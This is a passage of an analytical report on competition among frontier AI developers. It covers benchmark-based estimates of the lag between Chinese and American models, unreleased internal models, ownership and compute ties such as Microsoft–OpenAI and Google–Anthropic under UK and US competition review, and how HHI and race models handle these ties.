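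The choice of tests explains much of this spread. V4 Pro performed like American models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model's estimated score must exceed the older leader's, instead of only coming close enough to pass the 5 percent test. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Six months is probably the better figure for an analyst who wants one number from this study.

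News reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than a time lag. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent in October. On the ECI, 8 points is about 5 percent of the leader's score, but that percentage depends on where Epoch AI happened to set the scale's zero.

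The lag also reflects a period when all developers were racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more useful question for a pacing agreement is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what those developers gain from American models, particularly through distillation. The more Chinese developers gain from American models, the stronger the AI Futures Project's argument that limits on American companies would also slow China. The lag could also grow without an agreement. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase it to nine months.

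### When test results mislead

A benchmark stops distinguishing good models from each other when most of them get nearly everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard can separate only models whose ability is close to that difficulty. For example, under the ECI formula with a slope of 0.2, models at 150 and 158 score 98.2 and 99.6 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, but 31 and 69 percent on one with a difficulty of 154.

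SWE-bench Verified, a popular public test in which models fix real software bugs, can understate the gap between models. CAISI's scores for four models ranged from 73 to 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the same four ranged from 41 to 78 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first test and 34 behind on the second. An analyst who used only SWE-bench Verified could easily have called the two models close rivals.

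The remedy is to replace old tests with harder ones. When it launched version 4.0, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. But scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, but this doesn't show that the models are equal. To measure lag, an analyst needs scores for old and new models on the same version, or an index like the ECI that links tests together.

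Contamination can also inflate scores, because a model can answer from memory if a test's questions and answers are in its training data. Developers can even tune a model to the kind of question on a test without seeing the answers. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers do more of this. If so, public scores make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

Private tests help with both problems and show a lag nearly twice as long, but they have biases of their own. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. *How far behind are open models* classes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as private, but OpenAI has had access to part of it, which could inflate the scores of closed models. The private estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too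 long, while the public one is probably too short.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, but scaling01 notes that the 35 included no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. The best safeguard against such selection is to fix the list of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI does.

Scores also depend on effort settings, which change how many tokens many models spend thinking before they answer. Moonshot scored Kimi K3 at maximum effort, which according to thezvi typically used many more tokens than its rivals in similar tests. Epoch AI now takes each model's best result across settings, according to AIgazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. That suits a race model, because a developer trying to finish first will use whatever effort works. A market study should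 compare models at similar cost, or at least report the cost beside the score. In AISI's hacking tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Finally, a developer can lead in one skill and be well behind in others. In the month Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end ranking, it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

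Specialised tests can also change the order among American developers. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tested models from autumn 2026 on tax work, the best Meta and xAI models scored higher than the best from OpenAI and Google. But the differences were small, and the top model, from Anthropic, passed only 10.8 percent of attempts.

An analyst could guard against this by requiring a developer to be near the front on at least two indices that share few tests. Averages can still hide a weakness that matters. According to Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work but 13.0 for science on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, so its total of 26.0 is far from both scores. For a race to automate AI research, coding and research skills should count for more than preparing tax returns or designing attractive web pages.

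### Models that outsiders cannot test

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the report is right, every ranking above compares developers' released models rather than their best ones.

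Public indices can't correct for the omission of unreleased models. On the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI has no results for models that developers use only internally. It also says its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too short, partly because of unreleased models. A market study can mostly ignore these models, but they could matter more in a race than any model on sale.

The lag between developers' internal models equals the public lag plus the time the leader held its model before release, minus the time the follower held its own. Drawing on the system card, in which the developer describes the model and its tests, scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave the model a limited release on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same and which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview,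 reached the public on 9 June, three and a half months after staff had a version of Mythos Preview.

A rival that matched Fable 5 six months after its launch and immediately released its own model would be six months behind by public dates but nine and a half months behind by Anthropic's internal date. This is only one case, and the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would shorten their true lag.

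Unreleased models can change the order too. At 14 ECI points a year, holding models back three months longer than a rival hides about 3.5 more points of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart in June, too close for public scores to show which had the better model. xAI was 12 points behind and would have needed about ten months of hidden progress at that rate to catch up. Unreleased models are more likely to reorder the leaders than to bring a distant developer level with them. A sudden internal jump would invalidate this calculation, and Axios's description suggests there may have been one.

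System cards can provide other evidence, because they sometimes give internal dates and scores that no outsider could have measured. Anthropic published a result for Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI, and scaling01 converted that result to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale. Fable 5 later scored 161 on Epoch's own index, so the conversion looks reasonable. But the developer runs the tests and chooses what to publish. A card also normally appears with a release, so it is more often evidence of a past lead than a current one.

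Published research can reveal a model that has no model card or release date. Epoch AI's data list an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind, dated May 2026, as unreleased and without an ECI score. If such a system produces a proof that others can check, its developer had at least that much ability by that date, even if public rankings didn't reflect it. The proof alone doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much people helped or whether the system works well outside mathematics. A developer that publishes nothing may lack the ability or may have chosen not to disclose it.

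Government evaluations fill part of the gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which comes closer to measuring the models' full ability than testing the public versions does. Estimates of computing power also help, because a developer without enough chips for a large training run is unlikely to be hiding a model that required one.

For a race model, the analyst could list each developer's public lag and add a separate allowance for holding time, perhaps zero to four months based on Mythos Preview. The analyst should leave the order undecided among developers whose ranges overlap. If a later system card gives a date of first internal use, the analyst can correct the lag for that period.

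## When linked firms count as one competitor

The market, compute and benchmark tests all count the twelve candidates as separate companies, but some of them own part of another, rent chips to it or license its technology. Counting two linked companies separately overstates the number of competitors if they act as one, but combining them misses the competition between them if they still make their own plans.

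An analyst studying twelve companies should check all 66 pairs for links. Aguirre did this in 2024 for 25 companies across the AI supply chain, checking all 300 possible pairs. Partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies were especially common, and Aguirre tentatively suggested that this was because labs wanted to secure computing power for large training runs.

### What each kind of link does

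A link between two companies can make one want the other to succeed, transfer technology between them, or let one block the other's plans. Most links do only some of these.

| Link | Example | Shared incentive to win? | Moves technology? | Gives a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | SpaceX and xAI | Yes | Yes, if the owner wants it to | Yes |
| Minority stake | Google in Anthropic | Partly, for the owner | Not by itself | Only with special rights |
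| Compute supply | Amazon to Anthropic | Mixed | Some technical knowledge | In effect, if exclusive |
| Revenue sharing | Microsoft and OpenAI | Partly | No | No |
| Licence | OpenAI's technology to Microsoft | Weakly | Yes | If it restricts sales |
| Hiring a whole team | Microsoft and Inflection | The rivalry ends | Yes, with the staff | Not needed |
| Shared investor | Salesforce in Anthropic and Mistral | Weakly | Possibly | Rarely |

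A minority stake gives only the investor an interest in the other firm's success, as with Google's stake in Anthropic. A compute supplier earns more when its customer grows, but if it also trains models, it may prefer to keep scarce chips for itself, which can stop the customer from growing. Revenue sharing rewards sales, which may or may not go to the developer that is first in the race.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had an exclusive licence in early 2025 to OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI could also use. The licence helped Microsoft keep up in the race, but it excluded some technology related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Microsoft might not have gained access to AGI if OpenAI had developed it. The two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025, so analysts would need to check whether the exclusion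 still applies.

Hiring a company's team can remove it as a competitor even if the company survives. In the Inflection case, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

Shared investors are common. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) lists the software company Salesforce as an investor in both Anthropic and Mistral, and Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection. Such an investor may not mind which of its companies wins, but this affects the race only if the companies' managers act on the investor's wishes.

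### From influence to control

UK merger law has three levels of control:

1. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's policy, meaning its strategy and commercial aims. It can come from votes, a board seat, or a supply or funding deal that the company depends on.
2. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without legal control.
3. *A controlling interest* is legal control.

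Under UK merger law, two companies stop being "distinct" when one has material influence over the other, de facto control of it, or a controlling interest in it. A move from one of these levels to a higher one counts as a new merger. The CMA accepts that there is no clear line between material influence and de facto control.

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much influence it gives. Amazon's 16 percent stake in the delivery company Deliveroo was enough for a review in 2019, partly because Amazon also had a board seat and supplied cloud computing, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*. A larger stake without votes or a board seat could give less influence.

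### Two findings about Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA treated Microsoft and OpenAI as no longer distinct when it assessed the Inflection deal in September 2024, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. In March 2025, the CMA found that the partnership was not a merger it could review, because that influence had not grown into de facto control. The two findings are consistent because the 2024 assessment depended only on whether the companies were linked.

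The CMA could no longer review the original link between Microsoft and OpenAI, because it normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or becomes known. It had not investigated in 2019 because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. Microsoft therefore lost little by accepting that it had held material influence over OpenAI since then. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had this influence.

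The CMA opened its investigation after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft hired Altman two days later and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. Altman returned to OpenAI within the week. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but found that Microsoft had not driven events. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's own executives and staff had organised the petition for Altman's return.

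The evidence on computing power was stronger. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, which gave it a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI and made it harder for OpenAI to work with companies that used other clouds. But in January 2025 Microsoft gave up much of its exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI began planning its own data centres with other investors. OpenAI had also raised money elsewhere and made a deal with Apple.

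*Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, concludes that examples of a company acting against its investor's interests are important evidence that the investor does not control it. It also notes that the partnership changed during the 15-month investigation, potentially in response to it. The CMA's finding therefore applies to a looser partnership than the one it began investigating.

The CMA did find that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own. The case is often summarized as "the regulator cleared it", which is misleading because the CMA never reached the question of whether the partnership was harmful.

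OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, and this matters most for a race model. On that evidence, OpenAI was a separate competitor in the race, even though Microsoft could affect how it sold the results. The case for grouping the two firms is stronger in a study of power over customers.

### The ties to Anthropic and Mistral

The CMA also looked at three smaller partnerships and found that none qualified for review, but its reasons differed.

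| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Main reason it fell outside merger review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Tiny stake and little dependence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No votes and several suppliers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, to a high degree | No recent move to de facto control |

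Mistral is easy to count as a separate competitor from Microsoft. Microsoft had invested €15 million, which would convert to a stake of less than 1 percent, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell its models on other clouds.

Google had a larger tie to Anthropic, though the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not disclose the size of its stake. Google had no votes or board seat. It had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly about technical matters. The technical focus counted as evidence against Google having influence over Anthropic, but a race analyst might worry about it more, because technical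 contact can spread know-how between rivals.

The consultation rights were in a side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. An outside analyst should assume that published descriptions of these deals leave out some terms.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, although Amazon had invested $4 billion and was Anthropic's main cloud provider. The question was left open because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the CMA found no product of which the two companies together supplied a quarter. Anthropic has since grown so much that its UK turnover is almost certainly above £70 million, so the decision is not evidence that the two companies are independent today.

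### The American study and what has changed since

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to Thurrott's *FTC Warns on Big Tech Partnerships with AI Startups*.

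According to the FTC, the cloud companies received equity, a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers also had to spend money on their partners' clouds, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025). Part of the investment therefore came back to the investor as sales. FTC staff were also concerned that information about AI models, development methods, finances and customers' usage could pass between partners. All three cloud companies develop their own models, so this information could reach a competitor.

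The study is useful for its facts about the contracts. It contains no finding that anyone broke the law, and it gives the staff's views, not the commissioners'. It carries less authority than its date suggests because it came out in the last days of the Biden administration. Its significance was still uncertain in August 2025, according to Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

Microsoft's tie to OpenAI has changed the most. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) describes how, in October 2025, OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 percent and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft lost one source of influence over OpenAI but kept a large interest in its success. Amazon is still Anthropic's largest investor, but Anthropic now gets its computing power from several suppliers,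 including Google and SpaceX.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, according to a November article in the International Business Times UK. SpaceX now fully owns xAI, so the two count as one competitor. The number of competitors stays the same, because SpaceX wasn't training frontier models of its own. The deal does change the money and equipment behind Grok, and perhaps its owner's priorities.

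SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it earns money when these two rivals of xAI expand. A separate xAI would not have had that incentive. In a market study, an analyst should count Grok's revenue but not SpaceX's rocket revenue. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so SpaceX's sales are included when the law is applied to xAI.

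### Whether merger law misses the point

Vaithyanathan argues that merger law is wrong to focus on whether a single deal gives one company control of another. Competition authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed eight deals between AI labs and large technology companies since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. Meanwhile, a handful of companies gained stakes in the leading labs, supplied their chips and learned about their plans. No single deal gave control, but together the deals could leave few truly independent labs.

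The cases support this argument less evenly than the total suggests. The Amazon case failed because Anthropic was too small, not because of how control is defined. In the Google case, the CMA looked for influence below the level of control and did not find it. Microsoft and OpenAI are the best example, because the CMA found a great deal of influence and could do nothing about it. Vaithyanathan also accepts that a broader test could catch ordinary investments.

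Barnett sees deals between AI labs and cloud companies as an efficient division of labour, because labs are good at research and cloud companies have the capital and data centres that research needs. Venture capital investors might never have funded OpenAI on the scale that Microsoft did, so without Microsoft it could have remained a little-known start-up. If authorities discourage such deals, model development may move inside the technology giants, leaving fewer independent labs.

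Barnett also points out that most of these relationships aren't exclusive. OpenAI has bought computing from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has reportedly undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Microsoft has backed several of OpenAI's competitors, which Barnett interprets as hedging because Microsoft doesn't know where the profits will be. Barnett puts the number of Microsoft's AI investments at about 96 companies in the article's text but 25 in a table, so the number is uncertain.

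Barnett is most convincing on entry, because a partnership can make a lab less independent and still be the reason it is in the race. He is less convincing on influence, where he infers from the public terms that Microsoft could not lock up OpenAI. The CMA read the companies' internal documents and found that Microsoft had considerable influence despite those terms. A deal can be efficient and also give the investor power over the lab, so an analyst can accept both Barnett's point about entry and the CMA's finding on influence.

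### Partial ownership in the HHI

Suppose four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. If the second and fourth firms count as one, the shares become 40, 40 and 20, and the index rises to 3,600. The effective number of competitors falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

The increase is twice the product of the two shares, here 2 × 30 × 10 = 600 points. Combining the two largest firms would add 2,400 points, while combining the two smallest would add only 400. Links between large developers therefore deserve the most attention.

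A minority stake falls somewhere between a merger and no link. The modified HHI, which economists developed for joint ventures and partial ownership, allows for this. When a firm sells more, it pushes down the price that everyone receives. Ordinarily it cares only about the loss on its own sales, which depends on its own share, s₁. If it also gives some weight w to a rival's profit, it behaves as if its share were s₁ + w × s₂. Multiplying by s₁ and adding up over all the firms gives

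modified HHI = HHI + the sum of w × s₁ × s₂ over every pair, counted once in each direction.

The table applies this to the example, with the second firm owning 27 percent of the fourth. That stake is about the size of Microsoft's in OpenAI, but the market shares are invented.

| Link | Weight the owner gives its target | Weight the target gives its owner | Modified HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
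| 27% stake, no influence | 0.27 | 0 | 3,081 |
| 27% stake, some influence (assumed) | 0.27 | 0.5 | 3,231 |
| 27% stake, full control | 0.27 | 3.7 | 4,192 |
| Full merger | 1 | 1 | 3,600 |

The figure is higher when a controlling owner has a small stake than when the firms fully merge. The owner keeps only 27 cents of each dollar the fourth firm earns but every dollar it earns itself, so it would sacrifice the fourth firm's profit to protect its own. The weight of 3.7 is 1 divided by 0.27. The other shareholders would probably object, so this row is best treated as an upper limit.

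The influence weight is the method's weak point because nobody has measured it. "A high degree of material influence" suggests only that it is above zero. The formula also assumes that firms sell the same product and maximise current profit, which fits AI developers badly, and it ignores computing contracts unless the analyst includes them in the weights. A range, from no influence to a full merger, would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure.

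A link between two firms adds nothing to the concentration index unless both have a share of the market. If OpenAI had 40 percent of a market for frontier models and Microsoft's own models had 2 percent, even a full merger would add only 160 points. Google and Anthropic both sell leading models. If they had 30 and 20 percent, a silent 10 percent stake would add 60 points and a merger would add 1,200. Google's partnership with Anthropic could therefore raise the index more than Microsoft's with OpenAI, even though the CMA found less influence in it.

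### Partial ownership in a race

The same reasoning applies to Gan's race model. Suppose one of three level labs owns 27 percent of another. When the owner improves its chance of the prize, half of the gain comes from the lab it partly owns, so it loses 27 percent of that half through its stake. The contest part of its racing hurdle falls from 7.5 to about 6.49 percent a month. The other part stays at 0.75, so the whole hurdle falls from 8.25 to about 7.24. It would fall slightly further if the owner also counted the damage a catastrophe would do to its stake.

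The other two labs' hurdles stay at 8.25 unless the owner can restrain the lab it partly owns. Treating this stake as a merger would lower the hurdle to 5.0 for every lab, which greatly exaggerates the stake's effect. A reasonable rule for a race model is to combine two developers only when one can decide the other's research plans, and to adjust the incentives otherwise.

Shared technology needs a separate adjustment. A licence that gives one lab every model another lab finishes keeps the licensee close behind, even without a stake or a veto. A race model that treats the two labs' progress as independent would overstate the chance of a large gap between them.

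### Countries as racers

Some race models have two players, the United States and China. This can be a sensible simplification because governments sign treaties, control exports and could order their developers to share chips or stop training. The four Chinese candidates also publish many of their models' weights, so each can build on the others' work. They may mind losing to one another less than losing to an American company, which in Armstrong's terms means enmity is lower within China than between the two countries.

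DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu release competing models and make their own research decisions. They can't pool their chips for one training run unless they agree to or a government makes them. American chip controls affect the prospects of all four but don't give them a common plan.

The difference matters when estimating whether China will catch up. Suppose each of the four has a 10 percent chance of reaching the frontier in a given period. If their chances are independent, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same supply of chips and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10 percent. An analyst can count China as one racer as long as they use the chance that at least one of the four succeeds, not the chance for the best-known company.

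Treating the American developers as one competitor is harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on benchmarks in mid-2026, xAI is suing OpenAI, and the White House Accord doesn't give its signers a shared research plan. Gan's baseline gives a 53 percent probability of catastrophe with two racers and 81 percent with four. Reducing the field to two countries would leave out the racing inside each one, which could account for most of the danger.

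A competitor is better defined as whoever can decide to speed up or slow down. For a treaty, that is usually a government, provided it can enforce the treaty at home, while a company usually decides the timing of its next model. An analysis covering both would place companies within countries and let governments limit the companies but not choose their research. Grouping developers by nationality also changes measured concentration. Mistral needs its own group in both race and concentration analysis because it is neither American nor Chinese.

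## Computing concentration from the chosen set

Once an analyst has chosen the developers and combined any that act as one, measuring concentration takes only simple arithmetic on their shares. The shares must add up to 100 percent of the chosen set, so adding or removing one developer changes everyone else's share too. Analysts mostly use three measures:

- The *concentration ratio* is the combined share of the largest few firms. CR4 covers the top four.
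- The *HHI* is the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares.
- The *effective number of competitors* is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

The concentration ratio needs the least data, but it doesn't reflect how the largest firms divide their combined share. Four firms with 20 percent each have a CR4 of 80 percent, and so do four firms with 65, 5, 5 and 5 percent. If twenty tiny firms split the remaining 20 percent evenly, the HHI is 1,620 in the first case and 4,320 in the second.

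### Adding ten small firms

The four firms in the partial-ownership example, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, had an HHI of 3,000. Suppose the analyst adds ten small developers, each with 2 percent of the enlarged market. Together they hold 20 percent, so the original four shares shrink to 32, 24, 16 and 8 percent.

| | Four firms | Fourteen firms |
|---|---|---|
| CR4 | 100% | 80% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 1,960 |
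| Effective number | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Band under the 2010 US guidelines | Highly concentrated | Moderately concentrated |
| Band under the 2023 US guidelines | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |

The number of firms more than triples, but the effective number rises by less than two. The ten newcomers' own squares add only 40 points to the index. It falls because the four large shares have shrunk. If the added firms hold a fraction f of the enlarged market, then

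new HHI = (1 − f)² × old HHI + f² × (HHI of the added firms among themselves).

Here that is 0.64 × 3,000 + 0.04 × 1,000. If the ten firms together held 1 percent instead of 20 percent, the index would be about 2,940, and the analyst could leave them out with little error. If a single firm held the whole 20 percent, the index would be 2,320. It is therefore worth estimating the doubtful developers' combined share before arguing about each one.

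### The American thresholds

Under the 2010 guidelines, a market with an HHI between 1,500 and 2,500 was moderately concentrated and one above 2,500 was highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800. The fourteen-firm market, at 1,960, is therefore moderately concentrated under the 2010 guidelines but highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines.

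The lower threshold, 1,800, is the older one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains that it was in force from 1982 until 2010, and that the authorities returned to it because they think it better reflects the law and the risks to competition. Five equal firms have an HHI of 2,000 and six have 1,667, so the 1,800 threshold falls between five and six equal competitors. The 2,500 threshold corresponds to exactly four.

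US antitrust authorities use these thresholds to screen mergers. In 2010 they presumed a merger illegal if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200 points, and in 2023 they lowered these figures to 1,800 and 100, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). It is not illegal for a market to be above the threshold, and merging companies can rebut the presumption.

*Concentration and Market Shares*, a section of the American guidelines from before 2010, warned that the HHI bands "suggest greater precision than is possible". It treated cases just above and just below a threshold as much the same. AI analysts should follow that advice and report the HHI itself. If they need a label, they should add the year of the guidelines it comes from. Du, for example, calls an HHI of 2,086 "moderately concentrated" in a paper from March 2026. That label was correct under the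 2010 bands, but the 2023 guidelines had already replaced them.

### Published figures for AI

Du's index covers the market for inference, which means running trained models for customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates several more indices for the model layer as part of a study of the whole supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an index for business relationships that involve AI models. It is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on the usual scale.

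| Source | Shares of | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Inference market, estimated | Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Du | Inference market, estimated | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu | Use on OpenRouter, by developer | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu | Model releases, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Akimitsu | Model releases, by country | 2026, to July | 5,539 | 1.8 |
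| Cen and colleagues | Reported business links | 2022–2026 | 360 | 28 |

The figures here vary enough to support describing AI as either wide open or nearly a duopoly. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the studies counted.

The two indices for model releases both use Epoch AI's data, but one groups the models by developer and gives an HHI of 490, while the other groups them by country and gives 5,539. They also cover different years, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. The developer index covers 2025, when Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give a country HHI of about 4,040 for the same models, so grouping explains most of the gap.

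The rest comes from the very small 2026 sample, which has only 23 models. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. Moving one model from the leading country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional, and the 2025 figure would be safer to quote.

The figure of 490 has a different weakness because its sample probably includes many models from well behind the leaders and counts each of them as much as a new flagship. About twenty developers with equal shares would produce that figure, which is more developers than the whole candidate list contains. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at its release, so 164 models could hardly all qualify in a single year.

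Du's figures come closest to what a competition authority would want, but their quality is hard to judge. The paper's data section describes prices, training costs and model features but gives no source for the market shares. Du acknowledges having no transaction volumes and estimating the shares from proxies. The result depends heavily on OpenAI, whose share fell from 65 to 34 percent over the three years. The square of its share makes up 4,225 of the 4,558 points at the start and 1,156 of the 2,086 at the end.

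If OpenAI's true share in early 2026 were six points higher or lower, with the other firms adjusting in proportion, the index would be about 2,370 or 1,890. Both figures are far below the one for 2023, so the fall is more believable than the exact level, provided that Du used the same proxy throughout. CR4 fell much less, from about 95 to 81 percent, because it isn't affected by business moving from the largest firm to the next three.

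The OpenRouter index is only slightly more than half of Du's, though they are just four months apart. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try small developers. The OpenRouter index also changes quickly. In early 2025, Anthropic's share was about half, which alone would have put the index at 2,500 or more.

Akimitsu uses the OpenRouter figure to argue that models are the least concentrated layer of the AI supply chain. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and advanced chip packaging 8,100. Du's figure would make models more concentrated than cloud computing but still far less concentrated than memory or packaging, so the main argument holds. Even if there are many independent developers, they may depend on one company, TSMC, for about 90 percent of advanced packaging.

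### Counting relationships instead of sales

Cen and colleagues' index instead measures each company's share of reported relationships. They searched public documents for 36 model providers and used a language model to extract the relationships the documents described. A relationship counts once for every month in which documents report it, regardless of its value, so a small partnership reported in five different months counts for more than a large contract reported in only one.

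The 1,204 companies in the models index also include chip suppliers and business customers, which are not competing developers. Cen and colleagues say that revenue-based shares would probably give a figure higher than their 360. That figure is useful for comparing models with other parts of the same network, such as computing hardware, which scores 540, but it shouldn't be compared with the merger thresholds.

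Their evidence on trends also depends on the measure. They conclude that concentration in the whole network has risen since 2022, because the Gini coefficient and the share of the top tenth of companies both rose. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all participants are equal to 1 when one has everything.) But the effective number also rose, so the HHI fell. Hundreds of tiny newcomers can make a network more unequal while the largest companies' shares shrink.

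Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, found a similar disagreement outside AI. They measured who owns a cryptocurrency token, using a public ledger that records every transfer. Four reasonable choices, such as which holders to count and whether to group addresses that belong to one owner, moved the HHI from 109 to 2,336 but changed the Gini coefficient by less than 0.003. Liu, Ji and Lin recommend reporting a range of results with the choices behind each one, which is sensible advice for AI too, where the data are much worse.

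### Choosing what to take shares of

| Share of | Tends to overstate | Tends to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Developers that record partners' sales in full | Free assistants and models built into other products |
| Tokens | Cheap models and models that write at length | Expensive models |
| Users | Consumer chatbots | Business and programming tools |
| Compute | Developers that use many chips to serve customers | Developers that get more from each chip |
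| Releases | Developers with many small variants | Developers with one very large model |

Revenue is the natural choice for a study of market power, since it reflects what customers are willing to pay. It works poorly for developers such as Google and Meta, which put their models into products that earn money from advertising.

Token shares can put the wrong developer in first place. Suppose one developer sells 20 million tokens at $10 per million and another sells 80 million at $1 per million. The first has 20 percent of the tokens but 71 percent of the revenue. Akimitsu reports that Chinese models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American models for 33 percent. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost roughly ten times as much as open models of equal quality. If American tokens cost ten times as much as Chinese ones on average, American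 developers would receive about 83 percent of the money.

User shares usually give the highest concentration, because ChatGPT is far ahead among consumers. ChatGPT received 50 to 60 percent of UK chatbot visits in April 2024, which implies an HHI of at least 2,500. The 80 percent share that xAI alleges in court would imply at least 6,400. One person can use several assistants, so user shares may add up to more than 100 percent unless the analyst rescales them.

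For compute, Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that five developers were using at the end of 2025 give OpenAI 28 percent, Google 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and xAI 10. The HHI is 2,219, close to the 2,000 that five equal firms would have, and the effective number of firms is 4.5. But some of those chips run models for customers instead of training them, and the estimates don't separate the two uses.

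Release counts are the easiest measure to collect and probably the least useful, because a developer can raise its share by publishing each model in more sizes. Release counts may still suit a study of how much choice users have among downloadable models, since extra sizes benefit users.

### How accounting changes revenue shares

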